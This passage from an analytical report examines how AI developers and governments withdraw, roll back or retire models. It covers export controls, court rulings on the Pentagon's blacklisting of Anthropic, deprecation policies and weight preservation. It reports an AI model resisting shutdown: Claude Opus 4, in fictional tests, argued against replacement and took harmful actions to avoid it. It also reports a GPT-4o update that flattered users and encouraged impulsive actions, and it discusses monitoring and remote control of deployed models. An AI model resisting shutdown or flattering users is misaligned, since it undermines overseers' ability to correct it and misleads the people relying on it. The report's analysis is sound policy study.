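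The June 26 approval covered more than 100 US companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), and did not mention Fable 5. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, a date also given in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). Some accounts say access returned on June 18, but Anthropic's timeline contradicts this, and the members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick that day referred to the model's "continued unavailability".

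Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks these commitments, and that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides no appeal. The firm represented a customer suing over the original order.

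Anthropic is also drafting a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale considers how much a technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's finding would presumably have scored low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same thing. For the most severe cases, Anthropic promises to start putting preliminary safeguards in place as soon as it confirms the severity. O'Brien and colleagues recommend commitments of this kind, but Anthropic's does not specify when it would withdraw a model altogether.

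### Legal powers to order a recall

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports and takes effect without public consultation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows Commerce to require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in certain countries. Lutnick used these powers to impose restrictions on foreigners from every country, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

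A more basic question is whether using a hosted model counts as an export, since the user never receives the weights. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that many lawmakers thought Commerce lacked the power to control it. The bill was still pending when Commerce lifted the controls on Anthropic.

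One argument for the government is that a rival can train its own model on a hosted model's answers, so giving someone access may pass on part of the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay responds that the deemed-export rule does not cover the version of ordinary software that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the readable source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests that some answers could also be controlled technology themselves, because they contain information needed to build or use regulated items, such as tools for cyberattacks. He thinks this gives the government a plausible case, but it would more naturally justify controls on dangerous answers than on the whole model.

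The order worked despite doubts about its legality. Anthropic complied the same evening, and the controls ended before a judge could rule on them. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case after access returned. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit a model's spread if they do not cooperate with the government before release.

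The European Union has a more explicit power under Article 93 of its AI Act, which lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the model poses systemic risk and the provider offers adequate safeguards, the Commission can make those commitments binding instead. A provider that does not comply with a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could not have used this power in June because it has applied only since August 2, 2026. The power covers the European market, so a provider could comply by blocking service only there, which is technically easier than sorting users by nationality.

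California nearly required developers to prepare for shutdowns. In 2024, its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and exceeded a threshold of computing power. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to build in a way to shut it down promptly and fully, and describe the conditions under which it would do so. This applied only to copies the developer controlled, and developers would have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not they were used in high-risk settings. SB 53, the narrower law he signed a year later, requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not require them to be able to shut their models down.

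## Rollbacks, retirement dates and promises to keep old models

Most withdrawals of hosted models have nothing to do with governments. Developers regularly change the models behind their products and switch off old versions, mainly to free up computers for newer ones. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists 20 versions of Claude that the company had retired by the end of November 2026. Developers also make promises about how long a model will stay available, which could make it harder to withdraw one quickly when they need to.

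### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI rolled out an updated version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

To update a model, OpenAI has it write replies, scores them using several reward signals, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. This time it added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. This signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

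OpenAI's automated tests gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they removed much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Free users had the old version back overnight, and Altman said paying users would follow later on Tuesday (The Decoder, 2025). The faulty version was therefore in general use for about three days before the rollback began,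 and for about four in all.

Most of that time was spent noticing the fault and deciding what to do. The rollback itself was slower than Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5, but stopping a service is simpler than replacing a model while people are using it.

The rollback was also easier because OpenAI ran ChatGPT itself and still had a good earlier version, and probably few people had come to depend on the new one in four days. Users had not asked for the flattery, so they had little reason to look for it elsewhere. Withdrawing an ability that some people badly want would be harder.

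OpenAI hadn't announced the update, because it expected the effect to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even small changes, to test for sycophancy, and to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch.

### Taking GPT-4o out of ChatGPT

OpenAI met much more resistance when it removed GPT-4o, a model that people liked, from ChatGPT at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. After users objected strongly, OpenAI brought the model back for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, assured users they would get ample notice of any future retirement, Nairametrics (2026) reports.

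OpenAI announced on January 29, 2026, that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, giving users 15 days' notice. Only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, which Fortune (2026) put at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. Business, enterprise and education customers could keep using it until April 3 in custom GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT that customers configure themselves, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

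Some of the remaining users had formed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o and disliked the newer models' guardrails, which discourage such relationships. According to VentureBeat, one critic argued that the campaign to save GPT-4o was evidence of a problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they fought its retirement. If that is right, the same fault can give a developer a reason to withdraw a model and also make the model harder to withdraw. This fault probably explains only part of the resistance, since other users objected because they would have to rebuild their ways of working.

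OpenAI kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months because subscribers complained. It might have ignored them if it had considered the model dangerous, but it was choosing between two products and could satisfy angry subscribers fairly cheaply by keeping the old one.

### How customers pin a version

People who use a chat app generally get whatever version the developer is running. Programmers who use an API have more control because they specify a model in every request.

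A name such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 refers to one dated version, or snapshot. Using a dated name, which programmers call version pinning, keeps software on the same version until the developer shuts that version down. Other names are aliases that the developer can point at a different model. Google switched the alias gemini-flash-latest to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. Programs using the alias got a new model each time without any change to their own code. Sometimes customers can't tell which model a name refers to. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), a post on a technology blog, notes that OpenAI's model pages do not identify the snapshots behind short names such as gpt-4o-mini.

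Pinning protects customers from a bad update, but it also leaves them on the old version when the developer repairs a fault. The developer must then either persuade them to move or shut the old version down. Pinning also doesn't stop the developer from changing the filters around the model, which are separate from the weights. This separation allowed Anthropic to add a new classifier to Fable 5 in July 2026.

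Before retiring a snapshot, a developer declares it deprecated. The model still works, but it has a shutdown date and usually a recommended replacement. Customers are supposed to test the replacement and change the model name in their software before that date, after which their requests fail. A program that calls a retired Claude model, for example, gets a "not found" error. OpenAI also shuts down versions that customers have trained further on their own data, along with the models they came from.

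GPT-4o has gone through this process piece by piece, as the dates in the January announcement and in OpenAI's *Deprecations* and its later versions show:

| Where people used GPT-4o | Announcement | End of service | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | January 29, 2026 | February 13, 2026 | 15 days |
| API, undated ChatGPT version | November 18, 2025 | February 17, 2026 | 91 days |
| API, May 2024 snapshot | April 22, 2026 | October 23, 2026 | 184 days |
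| API, August and November 2024 snapshots | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | 92 days |

Google often reroutes requests for its Gemini models instead of letting them fail. On October 8, 2026, it deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash, released eight weeks earlier, and began sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash the same day. Customers who had pinned the old name kept getting answers, but from a different model.

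Rerouting makes a recall less disruptive, so a developer should be more willing to carry one out. But it defeats the customer's purpose in pinning a model, and the replacement may behave differently enough to break the customer's software. When Google redirected Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash in December, it warned of several incompatible changes, according to *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Releasebot's copy of Google's announcements.

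### Notice periods and emergency exceptions

Companies promise very different amounts of notice, and the terms for one model can depend on which platform sells it.

| Service | Ordinary notice before shutdown | Emergency exception in the retirement policy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | 6 months for generally available models; 3 months for specialised versions and image models; as little as 2 weeks for previews | Yes, for safety or compliance |
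| Anthropic's API | 60 days for publicly released models | None mentioned |
| Google's Gemini API | Set model by model; in 2026, from no notice to 103 days for Gemini language models | None mentioned, but Google has replaced models without notice |
| Amazon Bedrock, models launched before September 7, 2026 | 6 months, with at least 12 months of service in total | None mentioned |
| Amazon Bedrock, later models | 6 months or 45 days, depending on the model | OpenAI's exception for GPT-6.1 Sol; none mentioned for others |
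| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic's 60 days for Claude; separate dates for OpenAI's models | None mentioned for Claude |
| Google Cloud | A "not before" date for each stable Gemini model; Anthropic's 60 days for Claude where Anthropic runs it, and Google's own dates where Google does | None mentioned for Claude where Anthropic runs it; for listed Gemini products, the terms of service decide |

OpenAI reserves the right to shorten its notice periods when "safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". In August 2026 its policy also said it would give as much notice as reasonably possible in such cases, but the current version omits that sentence. The exception also applies on Amazon's platform, at least for GPT-6.1 Sol, because AWS's *Model lifecycle* adopts OpenAI's terms for that model.

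A policy that lists no exceptions doesn't necessarily prevent an emergency withdrawal. Anthropic's schedule lists June 9, 2027 as the earliest retirement date for Fable 5, yet Anthropic switched the model off for everyone three days after launch. The schedule covers permanent retirement but not suspensions, so customers would have to read their contracts to find out whether Anthropic could suspend a model without notice.

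Anthropic has always given at least the 60 days' notice it promises before retiring a model. It gave about six months for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3, but it has given 60 to 62 days for every retirement announced since December 2025.

Google is less predictable. On September 18, 2026, it said that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and that it would keep serving them "until further notice". On November 2 it announced that from December 1 it would send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to another model. Customers of Gemini 4 Argon, which came out on October 13, learned on December 1 that they had two weeks left to use it. By contrast, Google gave 103 days' notice for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

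Amazon generally keeps Claude models longer than Anthropic does. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* lists April 8, 2027 as the end date for Claude Sonnet 4.5, more than four months after Anthropic stopped serving it. The gap was longer for Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic retired in July 2025 but Amazon continued to serve in Mumbai and Singapore until November 13, 2026, almost 16 months later. A developer that finds a serious flaw in an old model may therefore need a partner's help to withdraw it, even long after retiring it from its own service.

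Amazon has also given some customers less than the six months' notice its policy promises. On October 10, 2026, it marked Claude 3 Haiku for retirement in Mumbai, Singapore and Seoul, and it ended service there 34 days later. Customers in Zurich, São Paulo and central Canada got 31 to 43 days' notice. Customers in the regions where service ended on September 10 got the full six months. Amazon gives no reason for the difference, but the customers with short notice kept the model at least two months longer.

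A partner can also retire a model before its developer does. Patel (2026), in *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*, asked Microsoft about a notice that GPT-4o mini would retire on March 31, 2026. OpenAI's API is due to keep the model until January 14, 2027. Software that runs on both platforms as a precaution could therefore lose the model on two different dates.

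### Keeping the weights in storage

A company can retire a model from service without destroying its weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on November 4, 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of every model it uses significantly inside the company from then on. The promise lasts at least as long as Anthropic exists.

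Anthropic gives several reasons for retiring models with care. Some users value a particular model, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. Models might also have experiences or preferences that matter morally, though Anthropic calls this its most speculative reason.

The remaining reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced, especially by a model with different values. It mostly used ethical means, but it took harmful actions to avoid shutdown when the testers left it no other option. Anthropic hopes models will behave better in such situations if retirement is less final. The precaution is sensible because a model that resists replacement would be dangerous to recall. But the scenarios were fictional, and Anthropic presents no experiment showing that a promise to store the weights changes the behavior.

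Anthropic also promised to interview each model about its development and use before retiring it, and to record any preferences it expresses about future models, but it did not promise to act on them. In a trial of the process, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement but asked for more support for users attached to particular models. Anthropic then published guidance for those users.

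None of this obliges Anthropic to keep old models running. Storing weights is cheap, but the cost of serving models rises roughly in proportion to the number on offer. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the promises for going further than anything he had seen from other developers, but wanted practical ways for people to keep using old models.

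Anthropic has since gone further for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on January 5, 2026, but kept available to paying users of its Claude app and, by request, through the API. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, published that February, says the company chose this model because many users and researchers found it unusually interesting. Anthropic also set up a newsletter for essays by Opus 3, after the model expressed interest in writing outside its conversations with users. The company did not promise the same treatment for other models, though it hopes to make past models publicly available again eventually.

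Storing weights helps with recall mainly by letting a developer reverse a mistake. OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o in April 2025 only because it still had the previous version. But a stored model can't be used immediately. OpenAI needed about a day to restore a version it had been running the week before. Restoring a model after a year in storage would probably take longer, because the developer would have to free up chips and might have to adapt the model to newer software.

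The drawback of keeping old models is that the developer must protect every stored copy from theft for as long as the company lasts. Anthropic's promise also rules out deleting a dangerous model, one of the strongest corrections that O'Brien and colleagues describe, because the published commitment makes no exception for models that turn out to be too dangerous to keep. A developer could reasonably want such an exception, since a model that nobody should use again has little value in storage apart from research, and a thief could do great harm with it.

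### How far the promises bind

These promises put few legal limits on recall. Most appear in documentation that the company can edit, and a customer could enforce them only if its contract made them binding. Google Cloud comes closer to a legal commitment because a clause in its terms of service backs the notice it promises for the Gemini products it lists. Anthropic's promise to preserve weights is not part of any sale, so it is hard to see who could sue if the company broke it. The promise also does not specify who would get the weights if Anthropic closed.

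OpenAI's treatment of GPT-4o shows how much freedom a developer keeps over retirement dates. The company gave customers exactly six months' notice for GPT-5 and o3, which are due to end on December 11, 2026. It then gave three months for the last GPT-4o snapshots and for GPT-4.1. It gave no reason for the shorter notice, so customers can't tell whether it applied its exception for safety or compliance or ignored its own minimum. OpenAI has also moved up a deadline it had announced. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) reports that customers will lose the ability to start new fine-tuning jobs, which train a model further on their own data, on December 15, 2026, instead of January 6, 2027.

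In practice, the limits on a developer's power to withdraw a model come mostly from customers. OpenAI had no legal duty to restore GPT-4o in August 2025, but did so because subscribers complained. Businesses that have built products on a model can exert similar pressure, and O'Brien and colleagues worry about this dependence.

The record of routine retirements is weak evidence that developers would resist this pressure in an emergency. They usually retire a model when a better one is available and few people still use the old one, so they lose little and may save money. An emergency recall is more likely to involve a new model that brings in a lot of revenue. Routine retirements also rarely remove an ability, since the recommended replacement is usually at least as capable. One exception is Sora 2, a video model that OpenAI removed from its API in September 2026 after six months' notice,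 without listing a replacement.

If companies had not already made exceptions to these promises, I would expect the promises to matter mainly because customers would rely on them. A business that counts on six months' notice has little reason to keep a tested alternative ready, so a sudden withdrawal harms it more and the developer has more reason to hesitate. OpenAI partly addresses this by advising customers not to use preview models for critical work unless they can switch at short notice. It could give the same advice about all its models, since its safety exception covers them too.

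Developers can also reduce the damage by keeping a suitable older model in service, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.8 when it withdrew Fable 5. A model in storage probably could not have taken over that evening.

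## Government contracts and court rulings on who can switch a model off

Governments have more reason than most customers to fear losing a model suddenly, because they may be using it in a military operation. The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, cited this fear when it blacklisted Anthropic in March 2026. Anthropic sued, and the lawsuits produced a detailed record of what a developer can do once its model is running on another organization's network. A developer may have a contractual right to withdraw a model, but whether it can do so depends on who runs the machines. Anthropic's contracts limited the military's use of its Claude models, but the company had no technical way to enforce those limits.

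### How Claude reached classified networks

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the defence department has used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic makes for national security customers. Anthropic delivers each model to the department or to one of the department's main contractors, and users reach it through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Other contractors build Claude into products they sell to the government.

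The government vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, which allowed the company to support classified projects. In July 2025 the Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. A month later Anthropic agreed to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government through a deal with the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for federal agencies.

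Anthropic has much less control over Claude Gov than over the commercial version:

| Safeguard | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions | Anthropic trains the model before handing it over |
| Monitoring | Software detects harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervenes | Software records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the software cannot intervene |
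| Usage policy | Users agree not to use Claude for certain purposes | Partners agree to a shorter list of banned uses, which Anthropic cannot enforce by technical means |

The policy for military work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic cannot read the Department's prompts, so it would have to learn of any breach from someone else.

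In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. The government later cited this incident against Anthropic in court, although the incident did not involve Claude Gov.

### From a contract dispute to a blacklist

In autumn 2025 the Department wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, another of its AI platforms. It told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. He repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

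On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a company from sensitive government systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

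Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. He signed the formal determination on March 3.

The agencies switched Claude off themselves. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it immediately, GSA suspended it on a platform that GSA runs for other agencies, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The military gave itself up to 180 days to remove it. Hegseth declared that Anthropic would keep providing its services for up to six months, and Trump threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during the transition.

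The Department therefore planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, though it had just called the model a threat to national security. Presumably it had built Claude into more of its work than the civilian agencies had. The dependence that worried O'Brien and colleagues can evidently delay even a customer that is eager to stop using a model.

### What Anthropic could do to a model in use

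The government based its case on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if the company thought the Department had crossed one of its red lines. He also said Anthropic wanted a role in approving operational decisions. He later explained that at a meeting in December, Anthropic had suggested the Department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of the bans.

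Michael also cited an occasion when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. The news site Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links this to press reports about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. According to those reports, Anthropic had raised concerns about Claude's role with Palantir, a company that supplies software to the military. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

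A developer that can't see how a customer uses its model has to ask the customer. In this case, the Department treated Anthropic's question as a sign that the company might disable its software.

Anthropic responded with declarations from its chief science officer and its head of public sector work, who said that a deployed Claude model does not change on its own and that Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. Anthropic also cannot patch the model like ordinary software. To change Claude, it has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. The Department and outside cloud companies then test the new model with prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic answers the Department's questions and requests but does not run or supervise the tests.

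The government offered no evidence against this account. By the time Lin ruled, it had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a model in use, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. The Department had also audited its existing Anthropic software for malicious changes and did not claim to have found any.

This is better evidence than a company's product documentation, because the opposing side ran the systems and had every reason to look for a back door. But Lin ruled without a trial and accepted Anthropic's account because nobody had disputed it. Anthropic's incentive was also unusual, since it needed to show that it had no control over its models, while developers generally stress how much control they keep.

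### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and each had to be challenged in a different court.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
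| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome | Lin set the designation aside on August 27, 2026 | The court upheld the exclusion, 2 to 1, on September 25, 2026 |

Lin read Section 3252 as a law against covert attacks, such as hidden malicious code. Anthropic had argued openly for contract terms, and she saw no reason to think it would turn to sabotage if it lost the argument. She also found that the Department had not seriously considered milder measures, though it could have stopped buying Claude. The government's conduct also undermined its case. Michael had told Amodei on March 4, a day after the formal determination, that a deal was "very close", and officials later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos.

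Critics thought Lin had undervalued the military's need for certainty. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the think tank America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objects to a supplier of critical AI reserving control over lawful military uses. The military does need to know that a system will work, but the control Anthropic had reserved was only contractual. If the Department had ignored the bans, Claude Gov's monitoring software could not have stopped it.

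The D.C. Circuit reached its decision without finding that Anthropic had a kill switch. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis by a technology trade association, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, interpreted the 2018 act so that to "manipulate" a product meant to arrange, operate or control it skilfully, and to "deny" a function meant to decline to allow it. Neither term required a bad motive. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

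Anthropic told the court that it had no back door or remote kill switch. Katsas replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the Department cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber".

The two courts' decisions are compatible on how the technology works. Lin focused on the copy already in use and noted that the Department decides when to install another, while Katsas and Rao considered the successive versions the Department would need over the coming years. Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

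Katsas and Rao are right that a frozen model would soon be of little use to a military that wants the best available. Whether relying on the developer for new models makes it a security risk depends on how well the Department can test each replacement. Lin had only Anthropic's evidence that the tests were good enough, and it does not show that they would catch a change the developer had deliberately hidden. But the same worry applies to every AI supplier, so it is a weak reason for excluding only Anthropic, which differed from the others in having refused a contract term.

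The courts also disagreed about whether the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Lin found that it had. The restrictions had been in place for two years without any complaint about security, and Michael had written in his memo that the risk grew as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Katsas disagreed, in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). He reasoned that the Department had known Anthropic's views throughout 2024 and 2025, had given it a large contract anyway, and acted only after Anthropic rejected the term on lawful uses.

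Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" in the 2018 act covered only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, because it appears alongside words such as "sabotage". In her view, Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

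Henderson's concern also applies to recall. If declining to allow a function counts as denying it, a developer that openly reserves the right to suspend its model for safety might also qualify as a supply chain risk. The majority was ruling on limits to use, so its reasoning may not extend to recall. Even so, a company negotiating with the Department now has a reason to leave that right out of its contract.

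On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, preferably before all its judges. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. His prediction is based on only three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favored the executive. For now, the exclusion under the 2018 act stands. Lin's ruling does not lift it because her conclusions, with which the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel", concerned the narrower law.

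### Withholding the next version

The only real power Anthropic kept over the military's use of Claude was to stop supplying new versions. The same is true of any developer whose model runs on an air-gapped network, because the developer can't recall the version already there.

If Anthropic discovered a dangerous flaw in a Claude Gov model, it could warn the Department and offer a replacement. The Department would test the replacement and decide whether to install it. The flawed model would keep running until the Department installed the replacement. Anthropic could not impose the repair the way it imposed Fable 5's new filter in July 2026. Refusing to supply a new version would do harm, because the new version would contain the repair.

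A contract could give the developer a right to recall a model by requiring the operator to delete it on request. Government staff would still have to carry out the deletion, and the developer would have no way to check that they had found every copy. In the calculation of recall's value, the share of harm from copies the developer can stop would be zero for these installations unless the customer cooperated.

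Withholding a model is more useful against future dangers. A developer that does not trust a government with a much stronger model can decline to provide it. OpenAI had the same kind of control during its staged release of GPT-2.

The power to withhold new versions also gives a developer some bargaining strength, because its customer's copy falls further behind with every release. How much strength depends on whether the customer can turn to other suppliers. Hegseth told Amodei that the Department had many other vendors, none of which had raised Anthropic's concerns. If that was true, Anthropic could withhold Claude's next version, but the military could still get the next advance in AI from another vendor.

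The government might also try to override a refusal. Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude on the Department's terms. He chose the designation instead, so neither court had to decide whether the act could force a company to train a new model or remove restrictions from an existing one. In the meantime, a developer that withholds a model may be excluded, because the D.C. Circuit's ruling treats a developer's influence over future versions as part of the risk that justifies exclusion.

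### OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on February 27, 2026, the day Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI says it has more protection than Anthropic had because it does not rely mainly on a usage policy.

According to OpenAI, its models will run only in the cloud, with safeguards that it operates itself, including classifiers it can update. Some of its engineers and safety researchers have security clearances and will work with the government. OpenAI says it can end the contract if the Department violates the terms.

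OpenAI also refuses to install its models on "edge" devices, which are computers close to where the work happens, such as one inside a drone. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need such devices, so keeping the model in the cloud helps enforce its ban on those weapons. A drone that lost its connection could no longer use the model, but someone could still use a cloud model to help choose a target beforehand. To prevent that, OpenAI would have to depend on its classifiers and staff.

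All this comes from OpenAI's own account of the deal, written while it was publicly defending it. The contract language OpenAI published includes the limits on use but not the terms about the cloud, the classifiers or the cleared staff. OpenAI does not say who runs the cloud or how it would cut the Department off. If a partner or the government controls the machines, OpenAI might need that party's help to shut the model down, as Anthropic needs Amazon's help on Bedrock.

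In an internal message that the press later published, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He was writing about a rival hours after Anthropic lost the Department's business, and Anthropic's own arrangement had given it no working safeguards of this kind after delivery. If OpenAI's account is accurate, OpenAI kept considerably more practical control than Anthropic did.

The limits on use are weaker than OpenAI's summary suggests. The contract allows "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had rejected. It bars OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract ties the Department to the law and policy in force at signing, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published text cites a dated version of the Department's directive on autonomous weapons, but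 elsewhere it refers simply to "applicable law". On March 2, OpenAI added an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans and said intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

The right to terminate for breach that OpenAI describes also might not let it recall a dangerous model. If OpenAI found that its model could help someone build a weapon, the Department might not have broken any term, and then the right would not apply. OpenAI would have to rely on its discretion over the safeguards, which it says is complete. It could tighten the classifiers until they blocked the dangerous requests, or possibly all requests, as long as the Department could not reverse the change.

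The OpenAI agreement makes it harder to explain the case against Anthropic as a worry about technical interference. Michael feared that a supplier might change an AI system during an operation. Anthropic could not do this, yet the Department blacklisted it and on the same day signed with OpenAI, which says it can update the classifiers on a live system. The Department may have trusted OpenAI more, and OpenAI had accepted the wording on lawful uses. This fits the D.C. Circuit's view that the dispute was about a contract term, and suggests that the Department will tolerate a developer's control over the machines if it is satisfied with the contract.

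### Licences that a supplier cannot revoke

The Department was already trying to settle the matter in its contracts. In January 2026 Hegseth had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. In March GSA went further and drafted a procurement clause that would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's AI for any lawful purpose until the contract ended. GSA drew back from this in a June revision.

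An irrevocable licence takes away a developer's right to withdraw a model but leaves its technical control unchanged. A company serving the government from its own computers could still switch the model off, but doing so would break its contract, so it might hesitate in an emergency, especially if the evidence of danger was incomplete. An exception for serious safety problems would reduce that risk. The government could reasonably ask for something in return, such as prompt notice, an explanation and an older model to use in the meantime.

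The March draft would have made less practical difference for a model on the government's own network. The developer would have lost the right to object to continued use, but it could not have stopped that use anyway.

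## Frontier models installed on customers' own hardware

A developer that installs a model on a customer's premises can keep more control than Anthropic did with Claude Gov. It can seal the weights inside a machine that the customer owns but cannot open, and design the machine to stop unless the developer keeps authorizing it to run. Google sells two versions of its Gemini models for use on customers' premises. One shuts down if it loses contact with Google for more than half an hour, while Google says it cannot remotely shut down the other.

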